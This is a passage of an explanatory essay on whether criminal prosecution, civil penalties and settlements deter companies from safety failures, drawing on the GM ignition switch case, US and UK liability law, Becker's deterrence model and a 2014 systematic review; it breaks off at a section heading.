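# Does criminal prosecution of companies deter safety failures in engineered products?

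## Criminal and civil penalties after a fatal product failure

When a car, an aircraft, a medicine or an industrial plant kills people through a fault that its maker could have fixed, the state can prosecute the company or its managers, impose a civil penalty, or leave the victims to sue. It is not obvious which of these makes later products safer. General Motors faced several of them over an ignition switch that could slip out of position in a moving car and disable the airbags. In May 2014 it accepted a civil penalty of $35 million, which the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) called a record, and in September 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million in a deal that suspended criminal charges. GM also paid for a fund that offered victims $594.5 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to the fund's final report, reprinted by Autoblog (2015).

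### The legal routes

Each of those payments came out of a different kind of case. A civil penalty is money that a company owes the state for breaking a rule, without any criminal conviction. Regulators often collect it through a consent order, a negotiated civil settlement in which the company accepts penalties and duties. The usual pattern in the United States looks like this:

| Route | Who brings it | Standard of proof | Mental state required | Possible sanctions |
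|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuit | Injured people or their families | More likely than not | Often none, if the product was defective; carelessness in a negligence claim | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |
| Civil penalty | A regulator or government lawyers | More likely than not, if the case reaches court | Usually none: breaking the rule is enough | Money owed to the state, often up to a legal cap |
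| Consent order | A regulator, with the company's agreement | None, because there is no trial | None | A penalty plus duties such as reporting and faster recalls |
| Prosecution of the company | Public prosecutors | Beyond reasonable doubt | Whatever the offence requires, in the minds of people acting for the company | Fine, restitution, forfeiture, probation, exclusion from some kinds of business |
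| Prosecution of individuals | Public prosecutors | Beyond reasonable doubt | Usually the person's own intent or knowledge | Prison, fine, restitution |

Private lawsuits are the only legal route that exists mainly to compensate victims. A company can prevent them by paying people who agree not to sue, as GM did through its compensation fund. Many of the people it paid might have lost in court, since 61 percent of eligible claims involved factors such as alcohol, speeding or an unworn seat belt.

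A regulator can penalize a company without proving that anyone was harmed. GM was fined $35 million for missing a deadline, since US law gives a carmaker five working days to report a safety defect after determining that one exists. The fine was the legal maximum, and in announcing it the Department of Transportation asked Congress to raise the cap to $300 million. For a company as large as GM, the duties in the consent order probably mattered more than the money. GM had to give the regulator the full results of its internal investigation, speed up its recall decisions and meet officials to report progress. If it failed to comply, the government could go straight to federal court.

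A conviction allows a wider set of sanctions. Under US federal law, a judge can put a convicted company on probation for up to five years, order it to build a compliance programme and make it publicise its conviction, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Corporate Criminal Liability*. Fines for many commercial crimes start from a base set by the seriousness of the offence. In 2013 the base ran from $5,000 to $72.5 million, or higher if the gain or loss from the crime was larger. A culpability score then sets the range of multipliers applied to the base, which can be as low as 0.05 for the least blameworthy company and as high as 4 for the worst. A company with the $72.5 million base and the worst score faced a fine of $145 million to $290 million, and a judge could go above that range if the offence had put lives at risk.

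Only individuals can go to prison. American managers are generally liable only for crimes they committed, ordered, helped with or conspired in. The main exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which lets a court convict a manager without proof of intent or knowledge if the manager had the power to prevent a food or drug violation and did not. British law has a looser test for many regulatory offences. According to *Corporate Prosecutions*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, a director can be guilty of the company's offence by consenting to it, conniving at it or, under some statutes, allowing it through neglect.

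### How a company can be guilty

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and a company does not have one. English common law once held that a corporation could not commit treason or felony, although its members could. The United States and Britain overcame this obstacle in very different ways to establish corporate criminal liability, the rule that a court can convict a company itself for a crime committed by people acting for it.

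The American rule on corporate criminal liability comes from the Supreme Court's 1909 decision in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States*. The Court borrowed from tort law, which holds employers liable for what their employees do at work. Smith (2022), a critic of the doctrine, calls the decision "remarkably unreasoned", but it still governs federal cases. A company is guilty if an employee or agent committed the offence within the scope of the job and meant at least in part to benefit the company, even if the company had forbidden the conduct.

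The federal rule on corporate criminal liability is very broad. A company could be liable because one engineer hid a failed test to protect a launch date. The Congressional Research Service describes the law as less certain when no single employee knew everything and prosecutors want to combine what several people knew. This uncertainty matters for engineered products because the engineer who knows that a part is weak may never have met the colleague who reads the crash reports. Many US states have a narrower rule and may require misconduct by senior management.

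To convict a company in Britain under *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass*, a case from the early 1970s, prosecutors had to find a culprit who counted as its "directing mind and will". A 2018 ruling in a case against Barclays made this harder. Even a director did not qualify automatically, and had to have full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter at hand. The test made small firms easier to convict than large ones. *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), a government factsheet, attributes this to how firms are run. A small firm may have one or two directors who oversee everything, whereas responsibility in a large one is spread so widely that prosecutors struggled to find anyone who met the test.

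Parliament has since replaced most of this. For economic crimes committed from 26 December 2023, a company was criminally liable if a "senior manager" committed the offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, extended that test to all offences (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026). Whether somebody is a senior manager depends on their real influence over decisions, not their job title. Hargreaves (2026) stresses in *Section 250* that good internal controls are no defence. Britain's separate "failure to prevent" offences, which cover bribery, tax evasion and fraud, do allow that defence. The change is too new to have produced evidence about its effects on safety.

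### Settlements in place of trials

Large companies rarely stand trial. In the United States, only twelve corporations were convicted after a trial between 2006 and 2019, according to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*. Many companies plead guilty, and others sign a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) or a non-prosecution agreement (NPA). Under a DPA, prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company pays and meets set conditions. Under an NPA, they hold off from filing charges on similar terms. The Congressional Research Service attributes the appeal of these agreements to a common belief that an indictment will destroy a large company, which makes the company willing to accept terms that favour the government. Those terms can include dismissing executives, helping to prosecute them and paying for a monitor, an outside person or firm that checks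 whether the company complies.

GM's agreement had the usual parts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* lists one count of scheming to conceal facts from the safety regulator and one of wire fraud. Both charges concerned hiding the defect in the switch, not designing it. Prosecutors would seek to dismiss them after three years of good conduct. A monitor would review how GM handled recalls, shared engineering data and spoke about safety in public. CNN Money (2015) called the $900 million a criminal fine, but GM forfeited it in a parallel civil action, and no court convicted the company.

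Federal prosecutors now offer companies softer terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* (March 2026) sets out a policy for all corporate crime except antitrust. Under it, prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. Some companies that narrowly miss those conditions get a non-prosecution agreement. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, these agreements last less than three years, require no monitor, and set the fine 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the guideline range. *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Debevoise, describes this as part of a longer move away from imposing monitors.

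In Britain, deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) need a court's approval and are available only to organisations, for a fixed list of offences. SMB's *Taxi for “directing mind and will”! A suitable vehicle has arrived* points out that Parliament did not extend that list in 2026. Many companies that section 250 newly exposes to prosecution therefore cannot settle through a DPA.

Most companies convicted of federal crimes in the United States are much smaller than GM. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* counts 110 convicted organizations in fiscal year 2025, and its *Number of Sentenced Organizations Over Time* shows between 80 and 132 a year since 2016. Two thirds of the 2025 group had fewer than 50 employees, and 7 percent had publicly traded shares. The median fine was $500,000, but a few very large cases raised the average to $38 million. Only 5 percent of the cases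 were food and drug offences. These figures exclude deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, which peaked at 101 in 2015, about ten times the number in 2005.

Individuals are also less likely to face charges when the company gets a deferred prosecution agreement or non-prosecution agreement. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, whose figures *Corporate Crime and Punishment* uses, found that prosecutors charged individuals in 34 percent of these agreements from 2001 to 2014. In the Sentencing Commission's 2025 cases, which ended in convictions, the figure was 62 percent. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but the gap makes sense because the culprit in a small firm is easier to find and is quite often the owner.

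### Why the effect on safety is hard to measure

Punishing a company could make products safer in two ways. It could deter other firms and people from violations (general deterrence), and it could deter the punished company from committing more (specific deterrence). Either effect may depend on how likely the authorities are to detect and punish a violation (certainty) or on how large the punishment is (severity). Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) note in their systematic review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, that in practice corporate offenders face a low risk of detection and fairly mild penalties.

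It is hard to tell whether these penalties deter corporate crime, because no government counts how much of it there is. American statisticians estimate robberies and assaults every year from police reports and interviews with about 160,000 people, but they have no equivalent for corporate crime. Many researchers have instead used the number of prosecutions, which rises when companies behave worse and also when prosecutors work harder.

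Counts of complaints and reports have a similar weakness. After the Patriot Act required stockbrokers to report suspicious transactions, banks also filed many more reports, although their own duties had not changed. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* nonetheless treats a rise in such reports during the 2010s as a sign of more misconduct. One of its arguments is that consumers were not simply learning to complain, because complaints about mortgages fell after 2016 while other kinds rose. This is reasonable, though the article acknowledges that mortgage complaints may have fallen because fewer borrowers were behind on their payments.

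Even a count of deaths depends on someone deciding which ones the defect caused. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths when it settled the criminal case. Its compensation fund, which did no engineering analysis, had accepted 124 death claims by that December.

Fatal defects are also rare for any one company. Suppose a manufacturer produces one every ten years on average, at random. If prosecution changes nothing, there is a 37 percent chance that the next ten years will pass without one. If prosecution halves the risk, the chance is 61 percent. A decade without a fatal defect after a prosecution is therefore weak evidence that the prosecution reduced the risk.

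Under federal guidelines, prosecutors should weigh a company's past misconduct and how widespread the wrongdoing was. The firms they charge were therefore worse to begin with and may stay worse than their competitors even if the charge did some good, which can make prosecution look less effective than it is. Prosecution also tends to follow a company's worst year, and the next year is usually better regardless, which can make prosecution look more effective than it is. Differences in company size also complicate comparisons between convictions and settlements. Public Citizen's *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* reports that big corporations tend to get settlement agreements, while small ones tend to be prosecuted.

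New laws usually come with other changes. A government that raises penalties after a disaster is likely to hire inspectors in the same year, so if deaths then fall, it is hard to know whether the harsher penalties or the greater chance of being caught was responsible. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, American banks faced record fines, closer supervision and a new state regulator in New York within a few years of each other.

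Recalls are perhaps the most ambiguous measure of product safety. The Department of Transportation cited 1,299 recalls prompted by its investigations over ten years as a success that had helped reduce road deaths. But recalls can rise because cars have more defects or because carmakers report defects sooner. A company that conceals a defect, as GM did for about 20 months, also has fewer recalls while it does so.

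### Comparing changes between groups

These problems bias results in different directions, but weak methods seem to overstate deterrence. Simpson and colleagues found that studies without experiments or statistical controls were more likely to show an effect. The most useful evidence outside the laboratory comes from natural experiments, in which a change in law or enforcement affects some firms but not others. The standard analysis, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in affected firms with the change in unaffected firms.

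A hypothetical country exposes carmakers to prosecution for fatal defects but leaves truck makers under the old law. In the year before the change, defects kill 50 people in cars and 40 in trucks. In the year after, they kill 35 in cars and 32 in trucks. Car deaths fall by 15, but truck deaths fall by 8 without a new law, perhaps because brakes improved on both. The method subtracts the 8 from the 15, which gives an estimate of 7 deaths prevented by the law.

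That answer is right only if car deaths would also have fallen by 8 without the law. If the government sent extra inspectors to car factories at the same time, the 7 includes any deaths they prevented. If truck makers improved their designs for fear that they would be next, the law saved lives in trucks too and 7 is too low. The method can therefore miss some of the general deterrence it is meant to measure. A result of 7 could also easily be due to chance, because with numbers this small, and assuming deaths occur independently, the standard error of the estimate is about 12.5. At the same rates, it would take around thirteen years of data both before and after the change for the estimate to reach twice its standard error.

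## What economic theory predicts about deterring firms and executives

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. He saw no need for a special theory of the criminal mind, since in his account offenders want the same things as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The model seems to suit a carmaker, which already estimates the financial costs and benefits of most of its decisions, though it may describe impulsive crimes such as bar fights poorly.

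### The price of leaving a fault alone

Suppose a carmaker discovers a fault in cars that it has already sold. The repair costs C. If the company does nothing, there is a probability p that the authorities will find out and impose a penalty of size F. A company that wants the lowest average cost will make the repair when

C < p × F

Suppose a repair would cost a company $100 million, the fault would otherwise do an expected $400 million of harm to other people, and the chance of detection is 0.2. Any penalty above $500 million would give the company a financial reason to make the repair, because the expected penalty, a fifth of the full amount, would exceed $100 million. A penalty equal to the harm would be too small, because the company would expect to pay $80 million and so save an expected $20 million by leaving the fault alone.

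A penalty of $600 million would be enough for this fault, but not for one that did the same harm and cost $150 million to repair. To make the company bear the full harm, H, the penalty has to be

F = H / p

which here is $2 billion. The company then expects to pay $400 million for doing nothing, so it makes every repair that costs less than the harm it prevents. A regulator who sets penalties this way does not need to know the cost of the repair, which is useful because the company has every reason to exaggerate it.

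F includes everything the company would pay because of the fault, no matter who receives the money. If victims would win $1.5 billion in court once the fault was discovered, the state would need to add only $500 million to bring the total to $2 billion.

Certainty and severity are interchangeable in this formula, since a 10 percent chance of paying $4 billion costs the same on average as a 20 percent chance of paying $2 billion. Because inspectors are expensive and fines cost society almost nothing, Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine them enormously. He also cited evidence that real offenders respond more to certainty than to severity, which in his model means that they like taking risks.

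### A penalty ten years away

Fatal defects can take years to surface, and investigations take longer still. A company that discounts future costs at 7 percent a year treats a dollar due in ten years as about 51 cents today. A $500 million penalty due in ten years is therefore worth $254 million when the company decides whether to make a repair. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected penalty is $51 million, and the company does not make the repair. The table shows how large the penalty would have to be, assuming the company pays for repairs now and the $400 million is the harm's value today.

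| When the company pays the penalty | Smallest penalty that induces the repair | Penalty that makes the company bear the full harm |
|---|---|---|
| At once | $500 million | $2 billion |
| After ten years, discounted at 4 percent | $740 million | $2.96 billion |
| After ten years, discounted at 7 percent | $984 million | $3.93 billion |
| After ten years, discounted at 12 percent | $1.55 billion | $6.21 billion |

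If a company discounts future penalties at 7 percent a year, a ten-year delay in punishment weakens deterrence about as much as halving the chance of detection. A government could cancel this effect by charging interest on the fine from the date of the offence, if the company still exists and can pay.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. If the chance of detection is 0.2, a company with $300 million in assets has an expected $60 million at stake, and will not spend $100 million on a repair however large the statutory fine. Doubling the chance of detection would raise the expected loss to $120 million, enough to justify the repair. At the original 0.2 chance, a company worth $1.2 billion has an expected $240 million at stake, so it would make the $100 million repair but skip one that cost $300 million, even if that repair prevented $400 million of harm.

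Becker thought fines were better than prison wherever offenders could pay them, because prisons use up resources while fines only transfer money. When the harm exceeds what the offender owns, he wrote, the state has to add prison or some other punishment.

Hamdani and Klement (2008) point out in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that ruinous penalties can also weaken a company's reasons to police itself. If a firm's staff commit ten violations a year, each with a 0.2 chance of detection, and a single conviction would destroy the firm, its chance of ruin is 89 percent. Spending heavily on supervision to halve the number of violations would still leave a 67 percent chance of ruin. If each detected violation instead brought an ordinary fine, the same effort would halve the firm's expected fines.

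### Managers who gain now and leave

The model treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a manager decides whether to make the repair, and shareholders pay the penalty. Suppose skipping the repair adds $2 million to a manager's bonus, and the manager owns $10 million of shares in a company worth $20 billion. A $2 billion penalty would cut the value of those shares by $1 million. With a 0.2 chance of detection, the manager's expected loss is $200,000. The penalty would have to wipe out the entire company for the expected loss to reach $2 million. Even a penalty that large would not deter a manager who planned to sell the shares first.

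Steinbuch (2007), in *The Executive-Internalization Approach to High-Risk Corporate Behavior*, argues that this mismatch is common. Companies typically compensate victims "years, or even decades" after the original wrong, while the median chief executive's tenure had fallen to five years by 2000. Shareholders are poorly placed to intervene because executives control the information. Personal civil liability does not help much either, because usually only shareholders can bring those suits and the company or its insurer tends to pay.

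One of Steinbuch's examples fits Becker's model almost exactly. The American company Second Chance Body Armor sold bulletproof vests made of a fibre that weakened with age. In 2002 its executives wrote to the board that one option was to "continue to operate as though nothing is wrong" until a customer was killed or wounded, or until somebody else exposed the problem. The company kept selling the vests, and in June 2003 a police officer wearing one that was eight months old was shot dead. Steinbuch reports that prosecutors charged no executives in this case or in any of his others.

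He drafted a statute that would make chief executives and chief financial officers criminally liable for knowingly or recklessly selling a defective product, with up to ten years in prison if it injured someone and up to twenty if it killed someone. Subordinates would be liable only if they kept the evidence from their superiors. His main reason is that a manager cannot pass a prison sentence on to the company, and typically cannot pass on a criminal fine. A conviction also damages the manager's reputation and future earnings.

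Managers are also attractive targets because their power over employees makes them useful people to influence, even when they commit no crime themselves (Buell 2017, *Criminally Bad Management*).

How much the threat of prison deters a manager still depends on how likely prison is. If the authorities detect one fault in five, and prosecutors charge a manager in a third of those cases (roughly the rate for American settlement agreements from 2001 to 2014), the manager has a one in fifteen chance of being charged. Even if every charge led to prison, the manager would have to dread prison as much as losing $30 million for the threat to outweigh the $2 million bonus. Some managers surely would, but the risk is probably lower for senior executives, since Coffee (2022) argues that they are much harder to identify and prosecute.

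### Decisions that nobody makes

GM's faulty ignition switch is harder for the model to explain, because it is not clear that anyone at GM weighed the cost of a repair against the chance of a penalty. *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* (Steinzor 2015) draws on an investigation commissioned by GM, which found that the problem had passed through a remarkable number of committees and that "no single person owned any decision". The engineers did not realise that the switch disabled the airbags when it slipped out of position, even though a Wisconsin state trooper had made the connection in 2007 and his report was in GM's files.

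A defender of the model could reply that GM chose how much to spend on finding faults, and that a large enough expected penalty should lead a company to appoint somebody to read the trooper's report. Steinzor thinks the incentives discouraged finding faults, because a carmaker that acknowledges a defect has to research a remedy and pay for a recall. GM spent an estimated $3 billion on defect-related recalls in the first half of 2014, compared with the $35 million penalty for reporting the switch late. At a discount rate of 7 percent, postponing a bill for a year saves about 6.5 percent of it. So even if a company were certain to be fined $35 million, the fine alone would not deter it from delaying a recall by a year if the recall cost more than about $535 million.

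Steinzor concludes that executives will set up early warning systems only if they feel personally threatened. She wants prosecutors to investigate the three senior managers whom GM appointed in succession as "champions" to get the switch problem solved. But the federal offence of misleading the safety regulator about a deadly defect, which carries up to fifteen years in prison, requires a specific intention to mislead. That would be difficult to prove against people who did not understand the defect. Steinbuch's draft avoids this difficulty by making it a separate crime for top executives to neglect the internal controls that would reveal defects. It would cover executives at a company like GM, but it would also threaten people with twenty years in prison for running a badly organised company.

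Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, reject the assumption that managers decide by calculation. They draw on psychological evidence that people often decide by intuition and care about others, and that law can deter by expressing condemnation as well as by threatening a penalty. According to NYU's *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022), a summary of their argument, either kind of deterrence still works only if governments reliably detect and punish most offenders, which is almost the opposite of fining a few companies enormous sums.

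### Civil penalties in place of prosecution

Becker's formula works the same way whether F is a criminal fine or a civil penalty. The law professor Vikramaditya Khanna argued in 1996 that civil liability could therefore do nearly everything that corporate criminal liability does, and *What Rises from the Ashes?* (Khanna 2022) restates the argument. The main sanction against a company is a financial penalty, which civil courts can also impose. If a company can lose its licence after a conviction, a legislature could attach the same consequence to a civil finding.

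Khanna regards corporate criminal liability as a historical accident. English courts began convicting towns in the 1600s for neglecting roads and bridges, because public nuisance was a crime and there was often nobody else to hold responsible. Government agencies began bringing civil cases on a large scale only after the Great Depression. Now that they do, Khanna argues, a criminal case mainly adds obstacles. If having to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt halved the chance of a successful case, the penalty would have to double to deter as much.

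Khanna finds little evidence that the stigma of a criminal conviction, which defenders of prosecution often cite, hurts companies. Studies of share prices show no great difference between criminal and civil cases, and investors seem to react to how serious the wrongdoing was. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, he notes, people remembered the $5 billion that a civil jury awarded in punitive damages and forgot the $125 million criminal settlement. However, share prices would not show whether engineers at other companies came to see hiding a failed test as shameful, which is the kind of effect Arlen and Kornhauser have in mind.

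Investigative powers are a weaker argument for prosecution than they used to be, because American civil agencies can now demand documents and testimony much as prosecutors can, with fewer constitutional restrictions. In *Countering Capture*, Arlen (2022) argues that Khanna's comparison leaves out politics. Presidents and members of Congress can weaken a civil agency through its budget and its leaders, whereas 94 separate US Attorneys' Offices decide most federal prosecutions of companies. She also thinks prosecutors are better at getting companies to cooperate fully and more inclined to pursue the individuals responsible. Her argument is plausible but depends on American institutions, and the Justice Department's national policy of March 2026 probably leaves US Attorneys' Offices with less freedom than they had when she wrote.

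Khanna's proposal would keep criminal liability for individuals, so it would preserve the threat of prison, which only criminal law can impose. In *Corporate Crime Legislation* (2004), he went further and suggested that laws against corporate crime sometimes deflect blame from managers onto companies. On his account, anyone who thinks companies get away with too much should want fewer prosecutions of companies and more liability for their managers.

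The GM case shows a practical difficulty with Khanna's argument. The law capped the civil penalty at $35 million, while GM paid $900 million under threat of prosecution. Civil penalties can replace criminal ones only if legislators raise the caps, and companies lobby hard against that. Khanna observes that they lobby more against civil than criminal liability.

### When monitoring raises the bill

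A company that looks for wrongdoing creates evidence against itself. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), by the law professor Jennifer Arlen, analyzes the consequences when a company is strictly liable, meaning that it pays for its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them. Better auditing saves the company money by deterring some crimes, but it also exposes others that the company must then pay for, and this added cost can exceed the savings.

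If a manufacturer's engineers falsify ten safety tests a year, each doing $10 million of harm, and the authorities detect a fifth of them, the formula gives a fine of $50 million per detected test. The company then expects to pay $100 million a year. An audit would cut the falsified tests to six but raise the chance of detection to a half, increasing the expected fines by $50 million to $150 million. The company is therefore better off without the audit, even though it would prevent $40 million of harm. Doubling the fine would strengthen the incentive to avoid the audit, because the audit would then add $100 million to the expected fines.

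*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) proposes high penalties, with large reductions for companies that monitor their staff, investigate and report what they find. The reduced penalty should still equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. In the example, the audit raises that probability to 0.5, so the fine falls to $20 million per test and the expected bill to $60 million. Auditing then saves the company $40 million, which equals the harm the audit prevents.

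They would still impose some liability on the company, because a firm that escapes all liability by behaving responsibly does not pay for the harm its business still causes, and will produce too much. The Justice Department's 2026 policy on companies that report themselves is more lenient, although civil penalties and lawsuits may still follow.

Reducing a company's penalty for good behaviour requires someone to judge that behaviour. *Organizational Misconduct*, an abstract published by the University of Virginia School of Law, warns that courts and agencies cannot tell whether a compliance programme works, so companies adopt cosmetic ones that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. Reporting is easier to verify, but Coffee writes that companies rarely report their own misconduct despite the incentives to do so. A later section examines whether fear of prosecution also suppresses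 safety reports.

### Too much deterrence

A penalty can also be too high. If F were $5 billion in the original example, the company would expect to lose $1 billion and would spend up to that amount to prevent $400 million of harm. Epstein (2014), in *The Dangerous Incentive Structures of Nonprosecution and Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, argues that American prosecutors push companies into this kind of overspending. Money spent on excessive precautions can't be spent on better products, some of which would have been safer.

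His main evidence is that an indictment can do far more damage than a sentence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen faced a maximum fine of $500,000 for its part in destroying documents about the energy company Enron. The prosecution ruined a firm worth $9 billion and put about 28,000 people out of work, and the Supreme Court later ruled unanimously in the firm's favour. Companies that settle to avoid such damage can pay more than they would after a conviction.

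Prosecutors' mistakes also matter, because punishing careful companies burdens them and gives them less reason to be careful. Suppose companies that repair the fault still face a 0.1 chance of punishment. The repair then lowers their risk only from 0.2 to 0.1, and the smallest penalty that makes it worthwhile rises from $500 million to $1 billion.

Epstein's example from the car industry is less convincing. Toyota agreed in 2014 to pay $1.2 billion in a case about accelerator pedals that could stick or catch on floor mats. It had earlier persuaded the regulator to accept a recall of the mats alone, which its employees thought had saved the company more than $100 million. Epstein suggests that replacing the mats may have been the more efficient remedy. But the criminal charge concerned misleading statements to customers, and he accepts that prosecutors made a powerful case that Toyota had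 hidden information from the regulator. A regulator cannot judge whether the cheaper remedy is good enough if the company hides the danger.

### Predictions to test

These arguments disagree about what should happen when enforcement changes.

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Becker's formula, for companies indifferent to risk | Raising certainty or severity by the same percentage improves safety equally | One of them consistently works better |
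| Limited assets | Very large fines affect rich companies more than poor ones, while inspections affect both | Poor companies respond just as strongly to fines they could never pay |
| Khanna on civil liability | A civil penalty deters as much as a criminal fine of the same size and likelihood | The criminal fine deters more |
| Steinbuch and Steinzor on managers | Exposing managers to prison improves safety even if penalties for companies stay the same | Safety does not change |
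| Arlen on monitoring | Higher penalties with no credit for reporting lead to fewer audits and voluntary reports | Audits and reports hold steady or increase |
| Epstein on over-deterrence | Harsher enforcement raises costs or drives products off the market, with little reduction in harm | Harm falls by more than the added cost |

Studies of mines and workplaces can help show whether making punishment more likely deters violations better than making it more severe. If it does, the reason could be that decision-makers like risk, lack the assets to pay larger penalties, or decide by intuition. A fall in recorded violations, like a fall in recalls, could mean either that safety improved or that companies stopped looking for problems. Deaths and serious injuries are harder to hide, so they are a better test of whether products became safer.

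## Statistical reviews of corporate crime and of repeat offending

The broadest evidence on whether enforcement deters companies comes from a 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues, published through the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that produces systematic reviews of social policy. They ran 69 search phrases, such as "fine and corporate manslaughter", through 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies. Each study had to measure corporate wrongdoing and show how it varied with enforcement. The wrongdoing could be a crime, a breach of civil or regulatory rules, or a survey respondent's stated intention to break the law.

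The reviewers sorted enforcement into classes that included laws, punitive sanctions (such as fines, convictions and prison sentences) and regulatory policy. Regulatory policy meant anything that affects the chance of discovery, such as the number of inspections or an agency's budget. Studies that combined several of these into a single measure went into a class called "multiple treatments". Warning letters and other mild responses had their own class, but there were too few studies of them to report an average.

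Because the review counts both prosecutions and fines as punitive sanctions, its averages cannot show whether a criminal case deters more than a civil penalty. They also cannot separate the effect of certainty of punishment from that of its severity, since the category includes both studies of how likely prosecution is and studies of how much companies pay.

### Results for companies

The review averages results separately for individuals, companies and geographic areas, and the table gives those for companies. Cross-sectional studies compare companies with one another, while longitudinal studies track offending over time. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together, such as the size of fines and the number of violations. A standardized difference, d, is the gap between two groups' average offending, measured in standard deviations. A positive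 r or d here means that companies facing more enforcement offended less.

| Enforcement | Type of study | Effect sizes | Average | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Cross-sectional | 5 | d = 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.054 |
| Punitive sanctions | Cross-sectional | 10 | r = 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Punitive sanctions | Cross-sectional | 5 | d = 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 | 0.76 |
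| Punitive sanctions | Longitudinal | 2 | r = −0.053 | −0.12 to 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Regulatory policy | Cross-sectional | 18 | r = −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Regulatory policy | Cross-sectional | 8 | d = 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 | below 0.001 |
| Regulatory policy | Longitudinal | 4 | r = −0.169 | −0.61 to 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Regulatory policy | Longitudinal | 2 | d = 0.48 | −0.39 to 1.35 | 0.28 |
| Multiple treatments | Cross-sectional | 6 | r = 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 | 0.029 |

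If half the companies in a sample had been punished and half the sample went on to offend, a correlation of 0.083 would mean that about 46 percent of the punished companies offended, compared with 54 percent of the others. A reduction of that size would be worthwhile if punishment caused it. But the p-value of 0.11 means that an average at least this far from zero would occur about 11 percent of the time if punishment and offending were unrelated. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5 percent.

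This result does not show that punishment fails, because the confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.18. In the same example, punished companies might offend anywhere from 2 percentage points more often than the others to 18 points less often. The ten effect sizes were too few and too inconsistent to distinguish a useful effect from none. The five group comparisons are even less informative, since their interval includes both very large increases and very large decreases in offending.

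Longitudinal studies tend slightly to associate punishment with more offending afterwards. Simpson and colleagues speculate that heavy enforcement sometimes provokes defiance. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies that collected data on corporate offending for at least five years, offers a more mundane explanation. Regulators who find a serious violation tend to return to check whether the company has fixed it. They may find other violations on that visit, so the company's record can get worse because of the extra inspection.

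The same problem may explain the conflicting results for regulatory policy. The eight group comparisons show a large benefit, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.40 if the groups were the same size, while the 18 correlations average slightly below zero. Agencies send inspectors where they expect trouble, and inspectors find violations, so a simple correlation between inspections and violations could easily hide a real deterrent effect. The review concludes that none of the company-level results for regulatory policy was significant, although the largest one was.

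Across all classes and levels, 16 of the 25 averages pointed towards deterrence and four were statistically significant. If enforcement had no effect, one or two of the 25 would probably be significant by chance. Four is slightly more than that, but three of the four were only just significant, with p-values between 0.029 and 0.045.

### Why stronger studies find weaker effects

Weak methods can exaggerate deterrence. For example, managers who take the law seriously may both overestimate the chance of being caught and refuse to break the rules. A survey would then link fear of punishment to good behaviour even if the fear had no effect. An experiment avoids this by assigning the risk of punishment at random, so that cautious people are as likely to face a low risk as a high one. The review could compare experiments with other designs in only two categories, both concerning individuals, and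 the experiments found less deterrence in both. Studies that relied on self-reports also tended to find more deterrence than studies that used official records.

Statistical controls also weaken the estimates, because they remove differences between companies that have nothing to do with punishment. But they can remove part of the effect of prosecution too. Simpson and colleagues suggest that the bad publicity around a prosecution may be what deters companies. If so, a study that controls for publicity would find that prosecution itself achieves little. Yet if the prosecution caused the publicity, a government deciding whether to prosecute should count that deterrence as a benefit. The weaker estimates are therefore usually, but not always, more trustworthy.

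Older studies found stronger effects than newer ones in all but one of the categories the reviewers could check, perhaps because methods have since improved. Unpublished studies showed more deterrence than published ones in seven of nine categories, so journals' common preference for positive findings does not seem to be inflating the results.

A more serious limitation is that the review contains almost nothing about engineered products. Of its 159 effect sizes, 48 percent came from environmental offences, 30 percent from financial offences and 7 percent from workplace safety. Only one effect size came from consumer safety.

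A carmaker that ignores a defect and a factory that pollutes a river both save money by skipping a precaution that protects other people. But a regulator can test the river at any time, whereas a weak part may come to light only after several crashes. Punishment for a hidden defect is likely to be later and less certain, so the results for pollution may overstate how well punishment deters carmakers. They may also understate the effect, because customers can stop buying a dangerous car, while people who live by the river often buy nothing from the factory.

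### Does a mixture of measures work better?

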